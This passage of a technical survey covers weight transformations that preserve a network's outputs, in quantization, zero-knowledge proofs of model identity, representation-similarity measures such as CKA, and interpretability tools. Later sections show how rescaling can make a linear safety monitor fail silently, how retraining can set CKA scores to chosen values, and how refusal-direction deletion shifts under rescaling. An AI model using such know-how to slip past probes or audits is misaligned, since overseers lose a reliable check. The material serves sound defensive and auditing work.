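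A gain of 2 on the first coordinate doubles only that coordinate. After a rotation, the first coordinate is a mixture of all the old ones, so the same gain would double that mixture instead. To avoid this, one can first merge the gains into W, which comes directly after them, by replacing W with diag(γ)W, where γ is the list of gains, and setting every gain to 1. The rotated weights are then Qᵀ diag(γ) W.

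Each layer also adds its result z to the stream. Multiplying the layer's output weights by Q makes it add zQ instead. Since xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, the stream stays rotated. The embedding table, which supplies the initial stream for each token, becomes W_embd Q. The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, becomes QᵀW_head. All the layers must use the same Q because they share one stream.

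*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this result and extended it to models with LayerNorm, an older normalisation that first subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this subtraction treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from all others, so a rotation generally can't pass through LayerNorm. The solution is to build the subtraction into the preceding weights, which leaves a plain RMSNorm.

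SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its coordinates are ordered from most to least variation in the activations, then deletes the last ones to shrink the model. The rotation preserves the model's outputs exactly. The deletion changes them, but the loss of accuracy can be small. With up to 25% of the weights removed, Llama-2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy, and Phi-2, a much smaller model, kept 90%. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) generalises the idea by searching for rotations that make the weights easy to approximate with compact matrices.

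### Merged rotations and run-time rotations

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads outliers by rotating the residual stream with a random Hadamard matrix and adding further rotations inside the layers. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, Llama-2 7B had a perplexity of 6.1 with QuaRot and 83 with SmoothQuant. With QuaRot, average accuracy on six tests fell from 69.8% to 65.6% for the 7B model and from 77.1% to 76.0% for the 70B model.

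Some rotations preserve accuracy better than others when the model is rounded. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied 100 random rotations to Llama-2 7B and rounded the weights and activations to 4 bits. All 100 versions compute the same function before rounding, but afterwards the best was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. Even among random Hadamard matrices, the spread was 6 points. SpinQuant therefore learns its rotations by minimising the rounded model's loss while keeping the original weights fixed.

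Only some of these rotations fit into the weights:

| What the method rotates | Where the rotation goes |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Merged into all the weights that read from it or add to it |
| Values within each attention head | Merged into the value and output weights |
| Attention results, mixed across heads (QuaRot only) | Computed at run time, with the inverse merged into the output weights |
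| Queries and keys, after rotary encoding | Computed at run time on both, and cancels in their dot product |
| Input to W_down in the gated block | Computed at run time, with the inverse merged into W_down |

The last two rotations must be applied at run time because rotary encoding and the gated block's entry-by-entry product prevent them from being merged into the weights. Hadamard matrices are useful here because a computer can apply them quickly, using only additions, subtractions and one scaling.

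Whether the run-time rotations are worthwhile depends on the precision. Liu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 66.9% for the 16-bit Llama-2 7B. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, keys and values, the merged rotations alone gave 65.8%, and adding the run-time rotations brought no improvement. With all of these at 4 bits, the merged rotations gave 56.0%, and the run-time rotations raised this to 64.0%. On a laptop, the run-time rotations increased the time per token for Llama-3 8B from 59 to 64 milliseconds, compared with 177 milliseconds for the 16-bit model.

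### Accuracy at 4 bits in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work tries to find good rotations with less computation or storage. *Outlier Smoothing with Closed-Form Rotations for W4A4 Large Language Model Quantization* (2025) calculates them from formulas, without gradient-based search. *ConQuR* (2026) avoids both SpinQuant's training through the whole model and the large store of activations that other methods keep on disk. Other work drops the restriction to rotations. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that affine transformations can reshape the activations more flexibly, and ranks one such method, FlatQuant, as the best transformation-based approach up to that time.

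Choosing a rotation is difficult partly because it changes the weights and the activations together. *OptRot* (Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman, 2025) chose mergeable rotations to remove outliers from the weights, without using data. These rotations worked better than SpinQuant's for rounding the weights and also helped with 8-bit activations, but they did worse with 4-bit activations.

*ThinQuant* (Makni, Lucas and Mazumder, 2026) searches for a rotation that suits a few hundred activation vectors, whereas DartQuant, a 2025 method, uses millions. The largest coordinate after a rotation determines the step size. If one vector is a weighted average of others, no rotation can give it a larger coordinate than all of them have, so the search can ignore it. ThinQuant keeps vectors that are often the most extreme in random directions.

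The table shows average accuracy on nine tests, in percent, with weights, activations, keys and values at 4 bits.

| Model | 16-bit | SpinQuant | DartQuant | ThinQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 61.2 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 57.3 |
| Llama-2 13B | 64.3 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-2 70B | 69.5 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | 65.9 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 72.7 | 67.9 | 58.6 | 65.8 |

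SpinQuant, the oldest of the three methods, is still the most accurate on the three largest models, but the newer methods find rotations much faster. For Llama-3 70B, SpinQuant took 16.7 hours of chip time, DartQuant 111 minutes and ThinQuant 12 minutes. Makni and colleagues also processed Llama-3.1 405B on a single chip in just over two hours. With 4-bit weights and activations, its perplexity was 2.97, compared with 3.48 for QuaRot's random rotations and 1.44 for the 16-bit model. The Llama-3 models lose considerably more accuracy than Llama-2 models of similar size, so good results on one generation of models don't guarantee good results on the next.

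Newer Nvidia chips support NVFP4, a 4-bit number format that addresses the same problem by giving every group of 16 numbers its own scale, so an outlier reduces precision only within its group. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) tests methods for this format on models as large as Qwen3.5-397B. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that NVFP4 lowers accuracy on benchmarks with short prompts by 0.6 points in a model with 375 billion weights and by 1.1 points in one with 32 billion. It also compares versions with the same 4-bit weights. Rounding the activations to 4 bits lowered the score by 0.74 points, while keeping them at 8 or 16 bits removed the loss, so activations remain harder to compress than weights. These losses are much smaller than those in the table, but the models, tests and number formats all differ, so the comparison gives little indication of how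 much rotation contributes.

The tests behind the QuaRot, SpinQuant and ThinQuant figures cover common-sense reasoning and text prediction, and do not include refusals of harmful requests. Rounding can change those, so a developer should test them again after compression. (Rotation also changes what each coordinate of the residual stream represents, which matters for interpretability tools.)

### Proving which model produced an output

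A customer who pays for answers from a large model usually can't tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. The provider could let customers check by publishing the weights, but these may be its most valuable property. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In *TeleSparse*, Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson (2025) try to make such proofs less computationally demanding for neural networks. The architecture, input and output are public, while the weights stay private. A commitment, a short piece of data that fixes the weights without revealing them, ties the provider to one model. Each proof shows that the committed weights produce the given output from the given input. A cheating provider with realistic computing power could not produce a valid proof for a wrong output.

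Creating the proof takes a lot of computation. The proof system, Halo2, lays out the calculation in a table whose rows must satisfy polynomial equations. Multiplying an activation by a weight and adding the product to a running total fits into one row. ReLU and GELU are not polynomials, so the system uses a lookup table that lists the permitted inputs and their outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. In some image networks, non-linear layers account for up to 80% of the prover's work.

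The list has to cover every value between the smallest and the largest input to the activation function. Maheri and colleagues store numbers in steps of 1/4,096, so inputs between −8 and 8 need about 65,000 entries. If a single neuron's input reaches 100, the list grows to about 442,000 entries, most of them for values that rarely occur.

Teleportation, the choice of the most convenient of many equivalent sets of weights, narrows this range by rescaling neurons. With a factor of 0.1, a ReLU neuron's input of 100 becomes 10. Maheri and colleagues search for factors that minimise the gap between the largest and smallest input in each layer, added up over all layers. The search changes each factor slightly and measures the effect, because ordinary gradient methods work poorly when the gap depends only on the most extreme neurons, which can change at every step. Tiny-ViT, a small image transformer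 with about 5 million weights, has only about 10,000 such factors, and the search took 50 seconds. The factors can't be too small, because an activation much smaller than 1/4,096 would round to zero.

The compensation is only approximate for GELU, which allows no exact rescaling. Maheri and colleagues rely on GELU behaving almost like ReLU for large inputs. When an input of 100 is reduced to 10, compensation gives the right result. But the same factor reduces an input of 2 to 0.2, where GELU curves, and the compensated result is 1.16 instead of 1.95. Shrinking the range therefore moves ordinary inputs into the region where the approximation is worst. To limit the damage, the search also penalises differences between the outputs of the original and the teleported model. This can keep the differences small on the inputs used in the search, but does not guarantee that they will be small on other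 inputs.

### How much teleportation saves

TeleSparse also prunes the network by setting half its weights to zero, which lets the prover drop the corresponding rows. Pruning changes the function, so its savings must be separated from those of teleportation, as they are in the results for three image models. The Tiny-ViT figures cover only its blocks of ordinary neurons, because teleportation doesn't affect attention.

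| Model | Change | Memory (GB) | Proving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | None | 120.2 | 564 |
| | Teleportation | 73.4 | 430 |
| | Pruning | 60.7 | 368 |
| | Both | 39.8 | 307 |
| MobileNetV1 | None | 139.0 | 779 |
| | Teleportation | 138.3 | 757 |
| | Pruning | 85.3 | 473 |
| | Both | 56.7 | 358 |
| Tiny-ViT | None | 1,002.2 | 541 |
| | Teleportation | 961.5 | 421 |
| | Pruning | 838.3 | 310 |
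| | Both | 814.5 | 256 |

The paper's abstract reports 67% less memory and 46% less proving time, but its introduction swaps the two figures. The abstract is right, since memory in the ResNet-20 rows falls from 120.2 to 39.8 GB (67%) and proving time from 564 to 307 seconds (46%).

Teleportation alone reduces memory by 39% and time by 24% on ResNet-20, but saves almost nothing on MobileNetV1. Maheri and colleagues suggest that the main burden in MobileNetV1 is the arithmetic rows, not the lookup tables. That would also explain why, after pruning has removed many of those rows, teleportation cuts memory by a further third, from 85.3 to 56.7 GB. On Tiny-ViT, teleportation alone reduces proving time by 22% but memory by only 4%.

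The accuracy loss of about 1% is relative. Inside the proof, ResNet-20 classified 67.9% of images correctly without pruning and 67.2% with it, a difference of 0.7 percentage points. Storing numbers in steps of 1/4,096 had already lowered accuracy by 0.8 points from the original model's 68.7%. For Tiny-ViT, accuracy inside the proof fell from 71.4% to 70.7%. These results combine the effects of teleportation and pruning, so we can't tell from them how much the GELU approximation contributes. For a ReLU network, teleportation should cause no loss beyond small rounding differences.

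Checking a proof takes only a few milliseconds, but creating one still takes a lot of memory. A proof for Tiny-ViT would need more than 10 TB without splitting the model. Maheri and colleagues split it into 24 parts, and even with both changes each part needed 357 GB on average. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 1,600 times as large as Tiny-ViT.

If such proofs become practical for larger models, an auditor could use them to check that a company's public model is the one that passed a safety test. The commitment would cover the weights after pruning and teleportation, not the original ones. If the company had only teleported a ReLU network, the original test results would provably carry over, apart from rounding. After pruning, or with GELU, the auditor would have to run the safety test on the altered model.

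## How far hidden representations can vary for one function

Function-preserving transformations are useful for compression because they can make activations easier to store, but they are a problem for researchers who study activations to learn how a network works. Neuroscientists compare an image classifier's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, and machine learning researchers compare networks trained from different random starting weights to see whether they have learned the same thing. A layer's representation of a set of inputs is the set of activation vectors it produces for them. Two networks are functionally similar if their outputs are alike, and representationally similar if their representations are alike. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that neither kind of similarity guarantees the other, and work out exactly how far representations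 can vary in a simple case.

Their network has two layers and no activation function, so any change of basis preserves its output. It turns an input x into a hidden vector h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for an invertible matrix Q, turns h into Qh. To describe a representation without referring to individual neurons, Braun and colleagues use the representational similarity matrix (RSM). It has one row and one column for each input, and each entry is the dot product of two inputs' hidden vectors. If the columns of H are the hidden vectors, then

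RSM = HᵀH

The change turns the matrix HᵀH into HᵀQᵀQH. A rotation leaves it the same because QᵀQ = I, but other choices of Q generally alter it.

Suppose the network only has to copy its input, and the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the simplest solution, both layers leave their input unchanged, so the hidden vectors are the same as the inputs and are 90 degrees apart. Now let the first layer add ten times the second coordinate to the first, and let the second layer subtract it. The hidden vectors become (1, 0) and (10, 1), which are less than 6 degrees apart. The network still copies its input exactly, but someone who saw only the hidden vectors might conclude that it barely distinguishes the two inputs.

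### Four families of solutions

Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that reaches the lowest possible training error and identify three smaller families among them. In the table, X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

| Family | What the weights minimise besides training error | RSM of the training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
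| Least-squares solutions | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm solutions | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

General solutions can differ in how they treat input directions that never occur in the training data, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image. Least-squares solutions give no output for those directions, but this does not limit their hidden vectors for the training inputs. To show how much these vectors can vary, Braun and colleagues used a task in which a network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task and arrange the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. The resulting RSM had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy. They call such representations task-agnostic.

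In the two minimum-norm families, the hidden vectors for the training inputs can only rotate together, so the RSM is always the same, although individual activations still look random. For minimum representation-norm solutions, items that are close in the hierarchy have similar hidden vectors. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. In the copying network, the squares of the weights add up to 4 in the simple version and 204 in the altered one, so requiring the minimum weight norm excludes the altered version.

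The two minimum-norm families differ in how much their hidden vectors depend on the inputs. If the first input of the copying task is changed to (2, 0) but its target stays at (1, 0), the two hidden vectors in the minimum weight-norm solution have squared lengths of 2 and 1, so the longer input also has the longer hidden vector. In the minimum representation-norm solution, both squared lengths are 1, the same as those of the targets.

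### Which pressures tie a representation to its task

The representations of trained networks and of brains often follow the structure of the task, and Braun and colleagues look for a pressure that could explain this. Generalisation cannot, at least in their networks. They prove that minimising the error on a second, unseen dataset only settles what the network does with directions missing from the first. Noise in the inputs doesn't explain it either. Noise with variance σ² adds

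(σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²

to the expected loss, and Q cancels out of the product W₂W₁. Robustness to input noise therefore selects the least-squares family, whose representations are still almost arbitrary. This had to be so, because generalisation and sensitivity to input noise depend only on outputs.

Noise in the weights is different. The hidden activations multiply any noise in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any noise in W₁, so large values in either place make the output less reliable. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the expected loss that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

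‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

Minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this sum, so robustness to weight noise forces the RSM to follow the task. In the copying network, the sum is 4 for the simple version and 204 for the altered one, so the same noise does about 51 times as much damage. For the one-neuron network used earlier to explain flatness, the sum is c² + 1/c², which is also its largest curvature. A preference for flat solutions therefore restricts the representation, even though it does not determine the function.

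Training methods that keep the weights small push in this direction, and ordinary gradient descent may too. Braun and colleagues regard this as a tendency of training, not a general law. Two networks may have similar representations because training favored small weights in both, not because the function requires that representation.

They also tested two standard methods for comparing networks, using networks whose weights drifted at random among equivalent settings. The first method fits a linear regression that predicts one network's activations from another's. Activations from least-squares networks predicted those of other networks well, even when the other networks computed a different function, because least-squares activations also carry information that the task doesn't need. Activations from minimum-norm networks predicted those of least-squares networks poorly, even when both computed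 the same function. The second method correlates the two networks' RSMs. Its scores fluctuated unpredictably unless both networks came from the two minimum-norm families, and networks from different minimum-norm families did not fully match even when they computed the same function.

### The same tests with ReLU

To test whether these results carry over to nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted one network's weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. They required only that the predicted digit stay the same for every training image. The network's scores and its predictions for new images could change, so the experiment does not show that hidden activations can vary this much while the network's function stays exactly the same.

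They also made four changes that keep the outputs exactly the same, at least for the training images. Such changes were enough to produce a task-agnostic RSM. They applied the changes to eight trained networks and then measured how much adding noise raised the test error.

| Change | Extra harm from input noise | Extra harm from weight noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale each neuron | No | Yes |
| Add neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero | No | Yes |
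| Duplicate each neuron and halve the outgoing weights | No | Yes, but less, because noise in the copies averages out |
| Change the weights that read directions missing from the training images | Yes | No |

With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error. This fits the linear theory, but the four changes work under different conditions. Rescaling works in any ReLU network. Adding and duplicating neurons makes the network larger, so a network of fixed size can vary in these ways only if some of its neurons are already redundant, as Farrugia-Roberts argues they may be in practice. The last of the four preserves the output only while the missing directions stay missing, which is why input noise changes the output.

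### What centred kernel alignment measures

Machine learning researchers often compare representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for this purpose. One first subtracts each neuron's average activation and computes an RSM for each network. CKA measures how well the two matrices agree. If X and Y hold the two networks' activations, with one row per input, the usual linear version is

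CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

A score of 1 means that the two RSMs are proportional, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

Rotating the activations, reordering the neurons or multiplying all the activations by the same factor leaves the similarity score CKA unchanged. Multiplying the activations by a general invertible matrix, or scaling each neuron by its own factor, can change it. Kornblith and colleagues knew that the next layer can compensate for an invertible matrix, but they still chose a score that depends on it because a layer often has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison. An invertible matrix can then turn almost any set of activations into any other, so a score that ignored all such matrices would be the same for every pair of networks. A score that ignored only rotations and separate scaling of each neuron would have the same problem, because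 every invertible matrix is a combination of these. Kornblith and colleagues also note that scale affects training, and that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar dominant directions. In their tests, CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks, while older methods failed.

Because of this choice, an exact rescaling can greatly lower the score. In a layer of 100 ReLU neurons whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, rescaling one neuron by a factor of 100 gives a CKA of about 0.10 between the old and new versions of the layer.

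### Changing the score while keeping the accuracy

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found another way to lower CKA. Copy a set of activation vectors and move some of the copies in the same direction by the same distance. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original and the copy approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √D

Here ρ is the fraction of vectors that stay in place, m is their average, s is the average squared length of all the original vectors, and D is the effective number of dimensions. Moving all the vectors but one has the same effect on CKA as moving that one the same distance in the opposite direction, because CKA subtracts the averages. With 10,000 vectors, 100 effective dimensions and a single outlier of typical original length, the limit is about 0.001. The move doesn't change the output if the next layer's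 weights are perpendicular to the direction of the move.

Davari and colleagues tested this on real activations from a small image classifier's last hidden layer. They moved the vectors of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and modified vectors fell to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

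Davari and colleagues then retrained the network to produce chosen CKA scores between its layers, while penalising changes to its outputs. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all the layers look alike, and 85.4% after they made them look as different as possible. They also drew a Christmas tree, a carrot and a sword in the grid of scores between layers, with accuracy never below 85.3%. In another experiment, they gave wide networks the score pattern of a narrow one, which removed a feature that earlier researchers had used to draw conclusions about wide networks. When they inspected one of the altered networks, they found that it had moved part of one class far away from everything else, much as in their theorem, though the training did not require this.

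Retraining can change the function a network computes, and two networks with the same accuracy can classify individual images differently. The experiments therefore show less about function than the rescaling example does, but more about CKA, because the scores went up as well as down. High scores can also mislead in other ways. The early layers of a trained network had fairly high CKA with those of an untrained network and those of a network that had memorised random labels, although their filters looked very different.

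Davari and colleagues recommend using CKA alongside other measures rather than abandoning it, and note that the changes they describe may never arise in many applications. They advise particular care with models whose training is unknown, such as those downloaded from the internet. A CKA score is weak evidence about a model if its supplier has a reason to influence the score.

### Later assessments of CKA

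Later papers have found errors in how researchers estimate CKA from limited data. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the standard estimate approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are many more neurons than inputs, because almost every pair of vectors is then nearly perpendicular and any two RSMs look alike. Brain studies often have this problem because they record many measurements for few stimuli. A corrected estimate removes the inflation, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) interprets a corrected score near zero as agreement no better than chance. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists, so the correction cannot be perfect. They propose a related distance that can be estimated without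 bias. Better estimates do not help with rescaling or outliers, which change the true value of CKA.

Activity that has no effect on the output can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) calculates a rough upper bound of √(k/P) on the CKA between two otherwise identical representations when strong irrelevant noise is added to one of them, where k is the number of dimensions in the original representation and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the bound is 0.1. Smaller drops can occur without noise. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes a representation in four neurons that depends on an arbitrary angle. Two versions with different angles can have a CKA of only 0.82.

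Several papers test how closely CKA tracks network behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes one study of language and image models in which CKA generally followed changes in behaviour less closely than orthogonal Procrustes did. Orthogonal Procrustes finds the best rotation from one representation to the other and measures the remaining distance. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) resets individual layers and tries to predict the effect on accuracy. CKA helped predict this effect, but less than measures of how far the activations or outputs had diverged.

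*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 58 image models and 12,459 pairs of layers. To measure functional similarity, Almudévar and Ortega connected the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer and checked how much accuracy remained. They tested both directions because a connection often works only one way. When one representation could reconstruct the other almost perfectly, the connected networks nearly always worked well. But many pairs also worked well together despite dissimilar representations. In networks without convolutions, CKA closely followed how well a rotation and a single scaling factor could map one representation onto the other (R² = 0.937). They did not test transformers.

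Almudévar and Ortega conclude that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, while Braun and colleagues say that the same representation can support different functions. These claims are compatible because they use "functional" differently. Almudévar and Ortega mean what a suitable later layer could read from a representation, whereas Braun and colleagues mean what the network's own later layer does with it, which can differ between networks with identical hidden vectors because their output weights can be quite different.

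### If every change of coordinates is allowed

Kornblith and colleagues limited the changes that CKA ignores because ignoring more would have left nothing to measure. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, John Wentworth applies similar reasoning to interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. He asks what a method could still find if its results had to stay the same under any smooth, reversible change of the coordinates that describe the activations, including nonlinear changes.

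Suppose a layer computes f. Let φ change the coordinates of its input and ψ those of its output. In the new coordinates the layer is

ψ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹

and the next layer undoes ψ, so the whole network behaves as before. Near any one input, the layer's behaviour is described by its Jacobian J, a matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The new coordinates turn J into AJB, where A and B can be any invertible matrices. A suitable choice turns J into any other matrix of the same size and rank, the rank being the number of independent directions that the layer passes on. Strong connections can become weak, and a dense pattern of connections can become sparse. Only the rank survives. If a layer with 512 inputs really depends on a summary of 22 numbers, it does so in every coordinate system.

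This argument applies to one layer near one input. In a chain of layers, the ranks of the products of their Jacobians are also preserved. Wentworth also finds structure that is not local. For example, a function that sends three of five values to one result and two to another cannot be relabelled into one that sends four to one result and one to another. For smooth functions, the corresponding structure is topological, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a circle or a line.

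Wentworth doubts that this is enough for interpretability. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries account for slightly less than half of what it needs. He expects sparsity to matter too, but some choice of coordinates can always make a layer sparse, so he looks for reasons to rule out some coordinate systems. One reason is that data has its own structure, such as which pixels are neighbours. He finds sensitivity to the weights the most promising reason. If a tiny change to the weights barely affects the network but completely changes the coordinates in which it looks sparse, an interpretation based on those coordinates is not robust. Braun and colleagues' later result on weight noise gives this idea some support, because the RSM was determined by requiring that small weight errors do little harm.

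### What an actual architecture allows

A reader of Wentworth's essay objected that activation functions such as ReLU already single out individual neurons. Wentworth replied that this is no longer enough once nonlinear changes of coordinates are allowed. He is right about descriptions, since a network can be described in any coordinates. But ψ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹ is usually not a matrix followed by ReLU, so no setting of the same network's weights computes it. The argument shows that little could be true of a network in every coordinate system, but it does not show that two trained networks with the same function can differ that much.

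Godfrey and colleagues' result on activation functions allows a much smaller set of changes. An invertible matrix for a layer of 1,000 neurons has a million adjustable numbers, but with ReLU one can only reorder the neurons and scale each by its own positive factor, which gives 1,000 adjustable numbers. These changes reorder and rescale the rows and columns of the Jacobian between two ReLU layers. Zero entries remain zero, so sparse connections stay sparse.

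Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, show that separately trained networks may differ even less. Suppose that at two adjacent layers, one network's values before ReLU are a linear function of the other's, plus a constant. Each ReLU neuron puts a bend in the next layer's values at the inputs where its own value crosses zero. A reversible linear map cannot remove a bend, so the two networks' bends must coincide. Each neuron used for the task in one network therefore matches a neuron in the other, apart from order and scale. If the task needs at least 900 neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 90% of them must match. Linear networks have no bends, which is why Braun and colleagues found that they can differ so much more. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for networks with no unneeded neurons and a sufficiently hard task, agreement at the last layer implies agreement at the earlier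 ones.

They infer that the choice of similarity measure matters little for hard tasks. This inference is too strong for CKA on ReLU networks, because their theorem allows each matched neuron to have its own scale, which can lower CKA. In the earlier example with 100 neurons, the two versions match perfectly by their standard but have a CKA of 0.10. Large trained networks may also have many superfluous neurons, which the theorem does not cover.

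How much a transformation can mislead a comparison therefore depends on where in the network the comparison is made. The next table combines the changes known to preserve the network's outputs exactly with the properties of CKA. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) gives a short proof of these properties.

| Activations | Known exact changes | Can they change CKA? |
|---|---|---|
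| ReLU neurons | Positive factor for each neuron; permutation | Yes, through the factors |
| GELU neurons | Permutation | No |
| Linear branch of a gated block | Non-zero factor for each channel; permutation | Yes, through the factors |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Turn and rescale each coordinate pair | Yes, through the rescaling |
| Values in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Yes |
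| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotation | No |

The values in an attention head are most like Braun and colleagues' linear network, since any invertible matrix can reshape them. Comparisons of the residual stream are safer, because the only known exact change there is a rotation. Retraining like Davari and colleagues' is not limited to these exact changes, so the limits in the table don't apply to it.

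## What a change of basis does to neurons, probes and feature dictionaries

Most interpretability research studies one network at a time. A researcher collects a layer's activations, fits a tool to them and uses it to work out what the network represents in that layer. If someone later replaces the network's weights with an equivalent set, for example to compress it, the layer's activation vector h becomes Ah for some matrix A, which is usually invertible. The outputs stay the same, but the tool is still fitted to the old activations.

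### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a list of weights w, one per coordinate of h. Training sets them so that the weighted sum wᵀh indicates some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. After the transformation, the probe needs weights w′ for which w′ᵀAh = wᵀh whatever h is. This requires Aᵀw′ = w, so

w′ = A⁻ᵀw

where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new probe gives the same reading as the old one on every input, so its threshold can stay where it was.

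A steering vector v is a vector that a researcher adds to h to change the network's behaviour, for instance to make it refuse more often. Since A(h + v) = Ah + Av, the vector to add after the transformation is

v′ = Av

The two rules are identical for a rotation, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose, but a rescaling changes probe weights and steering vectors in opposite directions. If A multiplies one neuron's activation by 10, the probe's weight for that neuron must shrink to a tenth of its value, and the steering vector's entry must grow tenfold.

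Some methods use one vector for both purposes. One example is deleting the refusal direction, a difference r between two average activations, from every activation vector:

h − r(rᵀh)/(rᵀr)

With r = (1, 1) and h = (3, 1), this gives (1, −1). If we make the second neuron's activation ten times larger and repeat the procedure on the transformed network, the difference becomes (1, 10) and the activation vector becomes (3, 10). The deletion then leaves (1.98, −0.20), which is (1.98, −0.02) in the old units. The same procedure therefore produces different interventions on equivalent networks, so their outputs after the deletion can differ too. Yao and colleagues' warning about "the" refusal direction applies here. The problem does not arise in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, where only rotations are known to preserve the outputs.

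Rotations also keep the angles between vectors, while uneven rescaling does not. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 10), which have a cosine similarity of 0.10. Someone who uses the angle between two features to judge how related they are would call these two related in the original network and nearly unrelated in the rescaled one.

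A change of basis can make a safety monitor fail silently. For example, a monitor might add two ReLU activations and raise an alarm when the total exceeds 5. A harmful request gives (2, 4), which totals 6, and a harmless one gives (1, 1), which totals 2. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes these to (20, 4) and (10, 1). The totals are now 24 and 11, so both requests set off the alarm. If the factor were 0.1 instead, the harmful request would total 4.2 and go undetected. Both rescalings leave the model's outputs unchanged, so no test of those outputs would reveal the fault.

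A developer who transforms a model must therefore transform its monitors too. This takes one matrix multiplication per probe if the developer has kept A. Otherwise, the developer can run the same text through both versions to collect pairs of old and new activation vectors, and can calculate A once there are as many linearly independent pairs as coordinates.

### Sparse autoencoders

A layer may represent more features than it has coordinates, which it can do if only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder tries to find them. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many more than there are coordinates, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

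h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The autoencoder computes the feature strengths as f = ReLU(E(h − b) + c), where E is the encoder matrix, b is a constant vector and c is a vector of biases. To adapt a trained autoencoder to the transformed network, one replaces E with EA⁻¹, each dᵢ with Adᵢ and b with Ab. Every feature then has the same strength on every input as before, so any existing feature labels remain valid.

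Training a new autoencoder on the transformed activations is a different matter. A common objective is to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h, λ sets the penalty for using many features, and each dᵢ must have length 1. A rotation changes neither the error nor the lengths, so the best dictionary simply rotates along with the activations. Multiplying all the activations by 10 makes the error term 100 times as large and the penalty only 10 times as large. The autoencoder will then tend to use more features per input, unless the researcher also multiplies λ by 10. Many training recipes avoid this by first normalising the activations to a standard average size. Autoencoders that fix the number of active features instead of penalising their total don't have this problem at all.

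Uneven rescaling is a problem for both kinds of dictionary because it changes how much each feature contributes to the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary has room for only one direction, and the activations contain a feature of strength 2 along the first axis and another of strength 1 along the second. Leaving out the first feature adds 4 to the squared error and leaving out the second adds 1, so the autoencoder learns the first. If the second axis is stretched by a factor of ten, leaving out the second feature adds 100, and the autoencoder learns that one instead. Real dictionaries have thousands of entries, but they also leave features out, and the scale of the neurons affects which ones. The absence of a feature for some dangerous topic from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

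### Reading neurons one at a time

Unlike work with probes and dictionaries, much of the older research assumes that a single neuron means something. Whether that assumption makes sense depends partly on which changes of basis the activation function allows. Godfrey and colleagues worked out the allowed changes for seven cases. The last column shows what each change does to the activations.

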